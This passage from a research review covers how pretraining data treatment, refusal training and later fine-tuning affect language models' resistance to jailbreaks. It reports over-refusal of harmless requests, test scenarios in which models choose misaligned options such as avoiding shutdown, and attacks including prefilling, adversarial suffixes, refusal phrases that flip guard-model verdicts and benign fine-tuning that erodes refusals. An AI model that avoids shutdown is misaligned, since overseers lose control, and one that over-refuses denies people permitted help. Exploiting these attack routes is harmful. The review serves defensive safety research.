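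A paired analysis might be more sensitive, since both models presumably received the same requests. The difference would be significant if the models gave different results on fewer than 59 requests, but the paper reports only the totals. None of these calculations accounts for variation between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues found strongly affects which jailbreaks work.

Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret. Strong steering raised the loss of the model with toxic data to 3.23, so its attack success rate could be lower partly because it had become worse at writing any text. The models also had no refusal training for the suffix to overcome. The experiment is better evidence about steering, which roughly halved the success rate in both models, than about pretraining data.

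### Why removal helps an image generator

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a better-controlled experiment on models that generate images from text. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing nudity, violence or weapons. They gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results.

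| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe output, safe prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (filtered) | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (unmodified) | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% (unsafe images duplicated) | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% (unsafe images duplicated) | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering reduced unsafe output from 28.2% to 18.3%, but the higher figure is for a collection to which they had added duplicates of unsafe images. Filtering the original collection would reduce unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth instead of a third. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but the same order, and filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The benefit did not appear with safe prompts, so a test of ordinary use would have missed it.

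The share of unsafe images seemed to matter more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2% of outputs across all prompts were unsafe when the training collection held 1 million images, and 20.6% when it held 7.9 million. This appears to conflict with Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and their share hardly did, but two differences between the experiments may explain it. All the image models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller collection saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. Souly's clean documents also never contained the trigger, whereas safe images of people show the model other ways to complete a prompt about a person.

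Removing unsafe images probably helps an image generator because drawing something requires detailed visual knowledge. A model trained without images of naked bodies would lack the detail needed to draw one, even if it complied with the request. The results by category fit this explanation: sexual content and nudity rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Whether a scene is hateful depends mostly on how ordinary things are arranged, as with the words in an insult. The image study is therefore consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' proposal that filtering works for precise knowledge but does little about propensities.

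Most of the unsafe output remained after filtering. When the researchers kept only training images that all four classifiers labeled safe, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. They suspect that the model combines individually safe parts into unsafe scenes. Part of the remaining risk comes from the text encoder, a separately trained component that turns the prompt into numbers. With the same filtered images, replacing a standard encoder with a version trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 14.7% to 9.6%.

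The image study also conflicts with Li and colleagues less than the titles suggest. It mainly compares models straight after pretraining, when Li and colleagues' clean model was also the less toxic one. Their claim is about models after post-training, and the image study has one result on that. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive images. Although all the images were safe, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% in the unmodified one. The advantage of filtering shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3.

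## Experiments that rewrite, label or reorder harmful text

A filter that removes harmful text also removes much of what a model could learn about harmful subjects. Developers can instead keep those subjects in the training data by rewriting the text, labelling it, or choosing when in pretraining the model sees it. Maini and colleagues combined rewriting and labelling. They pretrained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, and changed how they treated the harmful web pages from one model to the next.

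### Scoring and rewriting the web

The researchers first scored the web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two cheaper classifiers scored the full corpus. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Automatic scoring can go badly wrong. For example, one language model they tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

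Pages that scored 1 to 3 went to another language model, which rewrote them in twelve formats so that every sentence would be safe to read on its own. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which the speaker who declines also gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with people's names or with roles such as student and teacher. This could matter for jailbreaks, because the training data then includes refusals by speakers other than an AI assistant. They then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

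For some models, they also inserted the warning token at a random 5% of positions in the original harmful text. They never put it in safe text, so these models learned to predict the token around harmful text.

### Steering the reply away from the tag

The tag is useful because the model's own predictions now include a warning. If the tag becomes a likely next token, the text so far probably resembles harmful text. Maini and colleagues use this in a decoding algorithm called SafeBeam. Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, and SafeBeam modifies a standard version, beam search, which keeps several unfinished replies at once. It repeats four steps for each new token:

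1. Extend every unfinished reply with several likely next tokens, to produce a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, calculate the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the most probable candidates as the new unfinished replies.

At the end, the program returns the most probable reply that is left. Here is one step with invented numbers, in a search that keeps two replies at a time:

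| Candidate | Probability of the reply so far | Probability that the tag comes next | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 20% | keeps | discards |
| B | 0.025 | 1% | keeps | keeps |
| C | 0.015 | 12% | discards | discards |
| D | 0.005 | 2% | discards | keeps |

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, regardless of how harmful they are, so if all of them lead towards a harmful answer, it still keeps the least suspicious half. It also protects a model only while the developer controls the decoding, since anyone who downloads the weights can use an ordinary decoding method instead.

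### Refusals after benign fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues gave their models similar post-training, in which about 10% of the data taught refusal. They then tested the models on harmful requests from four public collections, putting all the requests plainly, without a jailbreak, even those from JailbreakBench. They describe the attack success rate at this stage as near zero for every version they compared, including the one with ordinary pretraining.

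The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate on plain requests after this fine-tuning. From the third row down, each row adds to the data in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
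| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. That is a large improvement, but the figures measure how well models still refuse plain harmful requests after unrelated training, not how well they resist jailbreaks.

The models' starting rates may also differ more than "near zero" suggests. According to the paper, the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies that the rate began at about 10%.

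The individual steps are less certain than the overall trend. The five-point rise from training on the safest text alone and the five-point fall from moral education are both well below Chang and colleagues' threshold of about 9.5 points for single runs, though that threshold is only a rough guide here because their test was different. The paper calls the gain from moral education the largest, even though rewriting and refusal dialogues each lowered the rate by more. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% across all three additions is much harder to attribute to chance.

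The last row changes the decoding as well as the data, so it does not show the effect of the tags alone. When Maini and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They conclude that the tags have to be present from pretraining. But the model with the 8% rate appears to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so the timing of the tags explains only part of the gap.

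The changes to the data had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with all the additions except tags.

The strongest sign that pretraining itself changed the models comes from a test done before any post-training. Given the opening of a harmful text, the standard base model continued it harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with the full set of changes. However, this test again used no jailbreaks.

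### When to introduce the changes

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the start of pretraining. Several of the same researchers later tested other schedules in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. One received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start (0%), and two others received them after training on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens. The fourth, which they label 100%, trained on only safe text throughout.

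The best starting point depended on the test and on the decoding method:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, openings of harmful texts | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training, plain requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning, plain requests | about 20% | 0% |
| After post-training, adversarial suffix search | no noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

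With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. A short initial period of training on safe text seemed to help, and the researchers suggest that a model learns more from safety examples once it has a grasp of language and the world. SafeBeam relies on a close association between the tag and harmful text, which would explain why it worked best on plain requests when the model had seen the tags from the beginning.

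Only the last row reports a jailbreak test. With ordinary decoding, the schedule made no noticeable difference to how often adversarial suffixes worked, even though it affected the response to plain requests. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% were much more resistant than the other two. The 0% model's worse result is odd, because it did best with SafeBeam on every plain test. The researchers did not design the suffix search to get around the tag. SafeBeam might work less well against an attacker who knew about the tag and searched for a suffix that made it less likely.

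A later start also means less safety text, so the experiment does not isolate timing. The model that switched to the new mix 60% of the way through pretraining trained on it for 240 billion tokens, while the model that used it from the start trained on it for all 600 billion. The researchers argue that the amount cannot be the whole explanation, because more safety text did not consistently produce safer models. But they appear to have pretrained only one model per schedule, so chance differences between runs could also have caused the inconsistency.

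Models trained mostly on safe text did worse on a trivia test. Accuracy was 12.7% for the model that trained on rewritten pages from the start, but about 6% for the models that began using them 60% of the way through training or never did. This is probably because the rewritten pages contain facts that the safe-only text lacks.

### Safety checks at regular intervals

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a label after each one, rather than placing tags at random positions near harmful text. The label, which they call a safety reflection, is a short verdict from an automatic classifier, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. They put the end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop writing once it has produced something unsafe.

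They added the same checks to the example replies in post-training, along with a check of the user's request at the start of each reply. The finished model writes these checks as it generates a reply and needs no special decoding method.

The method should help most when a reply has already begun by agreeing, as in a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the first words of the reply and lets the model continue. By then it is too late for a model that refuses only at the beginning, but a model that checks every passage can still refuse a few sentences later.

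The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without reflections at each stage. In the prefilling test, they started the model's reply to each of 330 requests with the first 20 characters of a harmful reply. They also ran an adversarial suffix search on two sets of requests. The table gives the share of replies that a language-model judge considered compliant. The judge counted even vague or partial help as compliance, so the figures measure the models' tendency to comply more than their knowledge.

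| Where the reflections appeared | Prefilling | Suffix search, AdvBench | Suffix search, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the protection came from adding reflections to post-training, which alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 46 points. Adding them to pretraining as well cut it by another 10. Reflections in pretraining alone did not help, probably because the model was then post-trained on thousands of replies without them.

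The extra benefit from pretraining on reflections is probably not due to chance, because the model trained on them in both pretraining and post-training did best at all four sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. That model also recognised 91% of unsafe replies in a separate test, compared with 80% for the model that learned reflections only in post-training. However, the post-training-only model's recognition improved quickly with size, so pretraining on reflections might add less in a model hundreds of times larger.

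Li and colleagues also attacked SafeLM, the model that Maini's team released. It refused nearly all plain requests, but prefilling and suffix search succeeded against it much more often than against the model with reflections. The comparison is uneven because SafeLM had different post-training and about six times as much pretraining text. Even so, rewriting, refusal dialogues and tags did not make SafeLM reliably resistant to jailbreaks.

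SafeLM also refused some harmless requests, including one for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and one for a nappy advertisement. It gave helpful answers to 89% of ordinary requests, compared with 96% for the model with reflections. Maini and colleagues had found no such drop in helpfulness when they compared their own models on harmless questions about sensitive topics. Their models shared most of their post-training, so that comparison would not have revealed over-refusal caused by post-training.

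Reflections survived later fine-tuning only when the developer controlled both the training data and how replies began. The researchers mixed about 30 of their own safety-checked examples into the new training data and made every reply begin with a check. The model then complied with almost no harmful requests after training on school mathematics, and with 7% after training on harmful examples. Without these two measures, the rates rose to 21% and 80%. Someone who downloads such a model could therefore remove most of its protection.

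### Harmful answers learned from safe text

Li and colleagues looked beyond filtering and rewriting partly because a model might learn to give harmful answers from entirely safe text. They tested this possibility in a setting with invented drugs and health outcomes, where they could control everything the model read.

In this world, saying that drug B causes heart failure is acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects. Answering someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person is harmful. The researchers removed all text of the second kind from the pretraining data. The data still included the side effects, as well as questions that went from a good outcome back to a drug, such as which drug lowers blood pressure.

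That was enough for the model to work out the harmful answers. After post-training, all the models refused plainly worded harmful questions. The table shows how often they gave the correct harmful answer after prefilling and after benign fine-tuning.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling | Benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful text rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
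| Harmful text removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

When the researchers removed every mention of a bad outcome, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73% to 54%.

This result is direct evidence that a model can rebuild what a filter removed, though the artificial world makes it easy. Each harmful answer is a permitted fact in reverse, and the model's training included many examples of reversing other facts. The result therefore applies best to harms that use widely known facts, such as dangerous combinations of household products. For these, a filter would have to remove the safety warnings too.

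### Pretraining text about AI itself

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model reads about AI, whereas the experiments above changed text about harmful subjects. Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this text how AI usually behaves, and then behave that way when told that it is an AI assistant.

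To test this, the researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed documents that mention AI or describe intelligent machines behaving badly, about 9% of the text. For others, they added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the text.

Each test scenario had two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column is for models after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

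| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and the advantage lasted through post-training. It also held in scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, where good examples cut the base model's rate from 40% to 6%. But adding them lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

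The content of the examples seems to matter a good deal. The researchers also tried adding fiction with kind AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion, but this worked much less well than documents that described the same sort of decision as the test and made the AI's choice explicit. These documents may have taught the model how an AI should answer this kind of question more than they changed its general character.

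When Tice and colleagues spread bad examples throughout pretraining, the model was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model, much as 4chan text made a model easier to correct. But when they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was about 42%, higher than for the unfiltered model. Good examples reduced misalignment at either point. Adding them only in the last stage gave a rate of 9%, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The team trained only one model on each mix, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

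The study reports no jailbreak tests, so it is not known whether good examples of AI behaviour would help a model refuse a harmful request inside a story. Two related tests give little reason to expect that they would. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Models trained with them kept their rates through benign fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions, but so did models trained without them, so that test could not show an advantage.

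### Whether a model has to see harmful text

Maini and colleagues think their model trained only on the safest text did worse because its pretraining data contained no unsafe patterns, so it could not learn how to respond to them. If they are right, filtering undermines refusal training. But that data also contained no refusals or moral education, and adding such examples may be why the other models were safer.

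The evidence that filtering does harm is weak. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% could be due to chance. In the study of timing, safe-only training produced the least safe base model. But every comparison model was trained on extra safety text, and none was trained on raw web text, so the result fits both explanations.

There is also evidence that a model can learn to refuse without harmful text in pretraining. In the artificial medical world, even the model pretrained on text with no bad outcomes refused plain harmful questions after post-training. Rathi and Radford likewise taught models pretrained on little medical text to refuse.

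Refusal examples cannot be the whole explanation either, because the rewritten pages lowered the rate by ten points before Maini and colleagues added any refusals. Those pages discuss harmful subjects responsibly but contain no requests or refusals. The result better fits a broader version of the rival explanation, in which a model benefits from good examples on the subjects and in the settings where bad behaviour would otherwise be likely. The mixture model predicts this benefit too.

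The two explanations are hard to separate because the good examples also describe harm. A refusal dialogue contains a harmful request, and many of Tice and colleagues' good documents show the AI considering a bad action before rejecting it. A model may therefore need some description of harmful behaviour, even if it does not need the harmful text itself.

The most useful comparison would add the same refusal dialogues to raw web text and to filtered text, but Maini and colleagues did not report a model trained on raw text with refusals. Tice and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for text about AI. Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate whether or not they had added good examples. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models with good examples were within about three points of each other. If exposure to natural bad examples were necessary, the filtered model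 should have done clearly worse.

Better recognition of harm does not guarantee refusal. In the study of timing, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text most accurately when they used the internal representations of the model trained on safety text from the start, but that model was not the safest under ordinary decoding. Li and colleagues trained one model on safety verdicts only during pretraining. Under prefilling, it complied with 65% of harmful requests, about the same as a model trained without verdicts. It resisted only when post-training also taught it to use the verdicts in its replies.

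## Experiments on refusal training and the fine-tuning that follows it

A model can learn accidental correlations from refusal-training data, just as it does from web text. For example, it might learn to refuse anything that looks like role play. Researchers can find these correlations more easily than those in pretraining text because refusal datasets are small and often public.

A small amount of refusal training data also greatly reduces harmful answers. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, turned the base model Llama 2 7B into an assistant using 52,000 ordinary conversations. The assistant gave harmful answers to 63.3% of plain harmful requests. When they added about 7,700 safe replies to harmful prompts to the training data, the rate fell to 3.3%, while the quality score for ordinary answers fell only from 6.9 to 6.7 out of 10.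 Even 1,000 safe replies cut the rate to about 22%.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals learned this way can be fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96% of its replies to harmful requests. The base version of the model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests when it wrote its own opening, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and a refusal. In ordinary text, someone who has just declined to help rarely goes on to help. Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the model's opening words.

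Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. This shallowness explains why prefilling works. As they supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

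The training data doesn't teach the model to refuse after it has started to help. People who write example replies either help or refuse, and they don't start helping and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the grader has little chance to penalise what follows one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that shallow refusals arise naturally when a model generates each token to fit the ones before it, and that this also causes weaknesses beyond the opening words.

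Researchers have since extended the effect of safety training further into a model's reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to prefilling and suffix search. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead presents the safety examples in stages. It measures how much less likely a model with safety training is than one without it to produce each token of a harmful answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability rose from 3.3 under ordinary safety training to 9.0. In natural logarithms, a typical harmful token became about 8,000 times less likely, compared with 27 times under ordinary training.

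*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of the training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few words. By overwriting the decision, the researchers could make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who can write part of the model's output can still target the decision. But the training also made the replies themselves safer, so a false decision does not undo all of its effect.

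### Three ways to teach refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of post-training on three base models: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and preference training. The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model refused.

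| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | Llama, harmless refused | Gemma 2 9B, jailbreaks | Gemma, harmless refused | Qwen3 8B, jailbreaks | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
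| Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised training on replies alone gave the worst results. It lowered jailbreak success by 8 to 16 percentage points and made the models refuse between a third and two thirds of the harmless prompts. Adding reasoning did little to lower jailbreak success on this test but reduced over-refusal in every model. It helped more on another test, which mixed plain requests with six well-known types of jailbreak. On that test, the success rate against Llama was 34.3% after ordinary supervised training and 6.7% after training with reasoning.

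Preference training resisted jailbreaks best, but its training data also differed. The two supervised versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference training needs paired replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety collection. A larger share of safety data could explain some of its greater resistance.

The methods also changed how the models computed a refusal. In all three models, supervised and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle layers.

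The researchers wanted refusal to be spread across the network, correctable with small edits, and possible to strengthen without damaging other abilities. No method achieved all three. When they pushed Llama's internal state towards refusal after supervised training, its accuracy on a small knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero. A similar push left Gemma's accuracy stable, but changing a single attention head hardly affected the attack success rate, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. These finer results need repeating, since the study trained only one model per method and architecture. Running the same finished Gemma model twice was enough to change its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance.

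### Whether thinking first changes the decision

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could give them time to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where chance is 50%. The first token itself predicted refusal much less accurately than the internal state did.

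The researchers then cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model write several answers from each. After only a fifth of the reasoning, answers from the same starting point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The text often contained apparent reversals, but about 74% of them came when the outcome was already almost certain.

An early decision can be a good one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. A more direct test compared the models with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same usual outcome either way, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refuse more. Existing methods for making reasoning safer mostly increased over-refusal.

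This is compatible with the benefit Nguyen and colleagues found, because they changed the training data, whereas Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in finished models. Training examples that explain why a request is harmful could improve a model's first judgement, even if the reasoning it later writes seldom changes that judgement. The largest of Ri's four models has about 20 billion parameters, so Ri's result may not hold for much larger closed models.

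### Learning the shape of a jailbreak

An obvious way to stop a jailbreak is to train the model to refuse prompts like it. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this with the prompts that worked best on each model:

1. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and had the model answer each one 64 times.
2. Three guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether text is harmful, voted on every reply.
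3. The researchers kept the prompts that had produced both safe and harmful replies, and ranked them by the share of harmful ones.
4. They trained the model on the hardest half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe replies.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this came to only about 1,200 prompts. The table also includes a random half of the prompts, and versions with an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts added. The ranges cover two test sets.

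| Added training | Jailbreak success | Harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, plus harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Without the lookalikes, jailbreak success almost disappeared, but the model also refused about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, refused more than nine in ten. This is probably because every prompt in the training data that looked like a jailbreak was harmful and had a safe reply, so a model could learn to refuse based on the prompt's form alone. Claude v1.3's over-refusal of role play may have a similar cause.

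The lookalikes weakened this correlation without removing it. Training on a random half of the jailbreaks and the lookalikes cut jailbreak success by about a third, but the model still refused 8 to 20 percentage points more of the harmless lookalikes than before. Because the training prompts and the main test came from the same collection, WildJailbreak, the results show how well the training carries over to similar jailbreaks and are weaker evidence about new kinds.

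### Guard models that trust a refusal

Guard models can also learn a shortcut, treating any refusal as a sign that the reply is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examines WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless. Developers of such datasets often use safety-trained models to write the harmless replies and models without safety training to write the harmful ones, so the data contains no replies that refuse and then help anyway.

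To test whether guard models had learned to associate refusal wording with safe replies, the researchers added a short refusal to harmful replies that were otherwise unchanged. WildGuard normally flagged 67% of the harmful replies in one test set. At least one of three refusal phrases reversed its classification on 38% of the whole set, more than half of the replies it had flagged. Unrelated sentences reversed fewer than 1%.

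More varied training data seems to prevent most of this. Two other guards were trained on a dataset whose developers had added 5,200 safe replies that explained the danger, changed the subject or offered other help. Refusal phrases reversed these guards' verdicts on only 5% to 6% of harmful replies, about the same rate as unrelated sentences. These guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the data may not be the only reason. Feng and colleagues found another remedy that needs no retraining. Suppressing a small number of internal components in seven guards cut the average rate of reversed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%.

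The shortcut also matters for jailbreak research because Chang's and Gupta's teams both used WildGuard to count refusals. If a model opens with a refusal and then complies, WildGuard may count the reply as a refusal. Chang and colleagues mostly found the opposite error when they labeled replies by hand, but the balance could differ for models trained to refuse more.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

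As a control, Gupta and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on its own replies to ordinary harmless prompts. That alone raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 1.1% to 6.8%, though other benign fine-tuning weakens refusal far more.

One explanation is that refusals are shallow. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the effect at each token. The model initially assigned the lowest probabilities to the opening tokens of the harmful answers, so training changed its predictions there the most. Six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Nearly all answers in harmless examples also begin by helping, so training on them should weaken refusals too, though less strongly.

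After benign fine-tuning, the model still seems to recognise harmful prompts but becomes more likely to comply with them. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after such fine-tuning. The states for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, but those for harmful prompts had moved towards the state the model is in when it complies.

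Some harmless fine-tuning data weakens a model's refusals much more than other harmless data. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 similar examples from a standard instruction dataset, all requests for lists. The rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 56%, compared with 75% after fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples. The researchers suspected that refusals weaken faster when the fine-tuning data resembles the data used to train the model to refuse.

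To test this, they compared the internal states that the two kinds of example produced in a model without safety training. They then trained some assistants on the safety examples most similar to a later task and others on the least similar. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on one of two harmless tasks, following general instructions or summarising chats.

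| Safety examples | Before | After general instructions | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All (about 7,700) | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Refusal training lasted better with the least similar examples in all four comparisons, and again in the same four on a 13-billion-parameter model, where the gap reached 10.3 points. If similarity made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all eight favoring the least similar examples would be 1 in 256. The individual gaps are less reliable. For instance, with 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the rate after fine-tuning on general instructions was 56.3%, higher than with either selected set.

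The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data, but no amount tested prevented the damage. Even with all the safety examples, the harmful rate rose about ninefold after fine-tuning on either task. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar examples use the same parts of the network, so new training overwrites the old. This could be a drawback of teaching good behaviour in the contexts where bad behaviour is likely, because later training in those contexts may be the most likely to erase it.

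### Choosing and rewriting the fine-tuning data

If some harmless examples do most of the damage, a developer could remove them. An ordinary filter for harmful text is poorly suited to this, because nothing in the examples is harmful. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how far each example would push the model towards compliance. They start with 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtracting the average internal state for the refusals from the average for the harmful answers gives a compliance direction, v. Each fine-tuning example then gets the score

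(h(example's reply) − h(model's own reply)) · v

where h is the model's average internal state over a reply. To save computation, they use the state at the end of the prompt in place of the model's own reply. A high score means that the example's reply is more compliant than the one the model would have given.

Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate to between 46% and 91%, depending on the model and dataset. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones gave rates between 0% and 10%, usually below the original model's. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to raise the rate most.

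In a more realistic test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The table gives attack success rates on plain harmful requests. It omits Qwen trained on Dolly because the paper's unfiltered results for that pair are identical to a row of its Llama 3 results, probably because of a copying error.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest fifth removed |
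|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Filtering helped every time, but only one model came close to its original safety. Removing more examples might help further, but it could also discard what the developer wanted to teach, since assistants often need to learn to give long answers to open-ended questions.

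Adding safety examples to the new data can work better. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, safe replies making up 3% of the chat-summary data cut the rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning from 29.7% to 2.7%. With the general instruction data, the rate fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%. A method that deliberately plants a trigger, by pairing a secret prompt with refusals in 1% of the examples, cut the two rates to 2.0% and 3.7%. The secret prompt has to be present when the model answers, so this method protects a model that a company runs on its own service but not one that people download.

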